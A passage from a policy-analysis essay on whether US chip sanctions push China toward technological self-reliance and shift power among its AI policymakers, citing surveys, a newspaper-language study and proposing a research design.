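People who are angry at Washington may also prefer retaliation to self-reliance. When a survey reported in China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* asked how Beijing should respond to American chip sanctions, restricting rare earth exports ranked above investing in Chinese chips.

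None of these surveys measured the opinions of AI officials. Steinberg and Tan found no consistent difference between the reactions of Party members and those of other respondents, which is mildly reassuring, but most Party members have no part in making policy. An official who deals with export controls every week would learn nothing from a reminder that they exist. Respondents may also infer the patriotic answer from a question about American hostility, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs warns that respondents in China may censor themselves.

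Public anger could still reach officials indirectly. The Chinese government asked for public comments on Trump's tariff threats in 2018 and later cited public opinion to justify retaliation. But Gueorguiev notes in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that there is widespread doubt about how much the public influences policy in China. The public probably has even less influence over whether a laboratory may share test results with foreigners, a question few citizens have considered.

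### What 482,220 newspaper articles show

The closest thing to a test of the claim comes from official newspapers, which different parts of the Chinese state publish for the public or for their own staff. In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) collected 482,220 articles on technology and innovation from 2005 to 2021. They counted monthly uses of terms about technology security, such as "network security", and of terms about decoupling, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

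Use of the security terms rose sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how widely the agency spied. Use of the decoupling terms jumped in April 2018, the month Washington banned chip sales to ZTE. Before then, only security newspapers had shown much concern about decoupling, and only occasionally. Afterwards the concern spread to general, economic and industrial newspapers. The science ministry's newspaper had written far more about international cooperation than about decoupling, but after 2018 it sometimes wrote more about decoupling.

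Tan and colleagues also checked whether Xi's rise to power could explain the change in 2013. Technology coverage did not change immediately after he took over in late 2012. In March 2013 he was still calling for more exchanges with foreigners on technology, and he began to mention network security only in August, after the leaks. This is good evidence that Xi did not arrive with the whole policy already decided.

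Officials may even have acted before Xi did. In July 2013 a newspaper under the finance ministry argued that government purchasing should free itself from foreign companies and powers. A single article can't show that agencies persuaded Xi, and he may have given private instructions earlier, but researchers could check whether officials also acted before him on AI policy.

The Snowden leaks also changed institutions. In February 2014 the Party set up a network security group chaired by Xi, and an industry ministry official publicly linked its creation to the leaks. That group later became the cyberspace commission, whose office is the CAC. American spying may therefore have helped strengthen the agency that became China's main AI regulator. However, Xi was centralising authority in many fields at the time, and spying is different from a ban on chip sales.

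Henry Farrell, who co-wrote the study, describes its results as correlation, not causation, in *Why China is going it alone on technology* (2025). Propaganda officials can tell many newspapers to adopt the same language, so a term's spread might show obedience to the leadership rather than a shared change of mind. The data also end in 2021, before the AI chip controls.

Tan and colleagues say that a new consensus may form because officials changed their beliefs or because some agencies lost power to others, and that researchers usually can't tell which happened. The study therefore supports the view that American actions pushed China towards self-reliance, but doesn't show whether any agency in Beijing gained power over another.

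### A test for AI policy

No published study appears to test directly whether US pressure shifts power among the people who make China's AI policy. A small research team could make a useful start with public documents if it tracked changes in personnel and duties as well as in official wording.

Before collecting any results, the team would publish a list of the events it plans to study. The list should include tighter US controls, the blacklistings of early 2025, and the periods when Washington eased limits on sales of Nvidia's chips. It should also include events that changed China's confidence in its technology without a new American restriction, such as the releases of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Mythos.

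For the six months before and after each event, the team would record which agencies issued AI documents or received new duties, and which scientists served on government committees or attended unofficial talks with foreigners. Attendance lists from the long-running Brookings–Tsinghua talks could show whether Chinese participants stopped coming after US measures. These lists would be better evidence than participants' opinions about their influence, though the organisers would have to agree to share them.

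Repeating these counts for a field that the chip controls barely affect, such as climate policy, would help to remove government-wide trends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after US measures security agencies' share of new duties rises from 20% to 35% in AI and from 10% to 18% in climate policy. The general trend would account for about 8 of the 15 percentage points in AI, leaving 7 that US pressure might explain.

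The claim would be considerably more credible if those 7 points appeared after blacklistings as well as chip controls, and shrank or stopped growing when Washington eased. If most of the movement followed ChatGPT and DeepSeek instead, Singer and Sheehan's cycle would explain it better. If every agency's wording changed suddenly just after a speech by Xi, but their duties did not change, that would suggest he had decided alone.

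Only about a dozen suitable events have occurred since 2022, several within weeks of each other, so the test could detect a large effect but probably not a small one. It would also miss anything the MSS did in secret. Interviews with retired officials might fill some of that gap, if the researchers could protect the officials and asked who attended particular meetings before asking what anyone thought of American sanctions.
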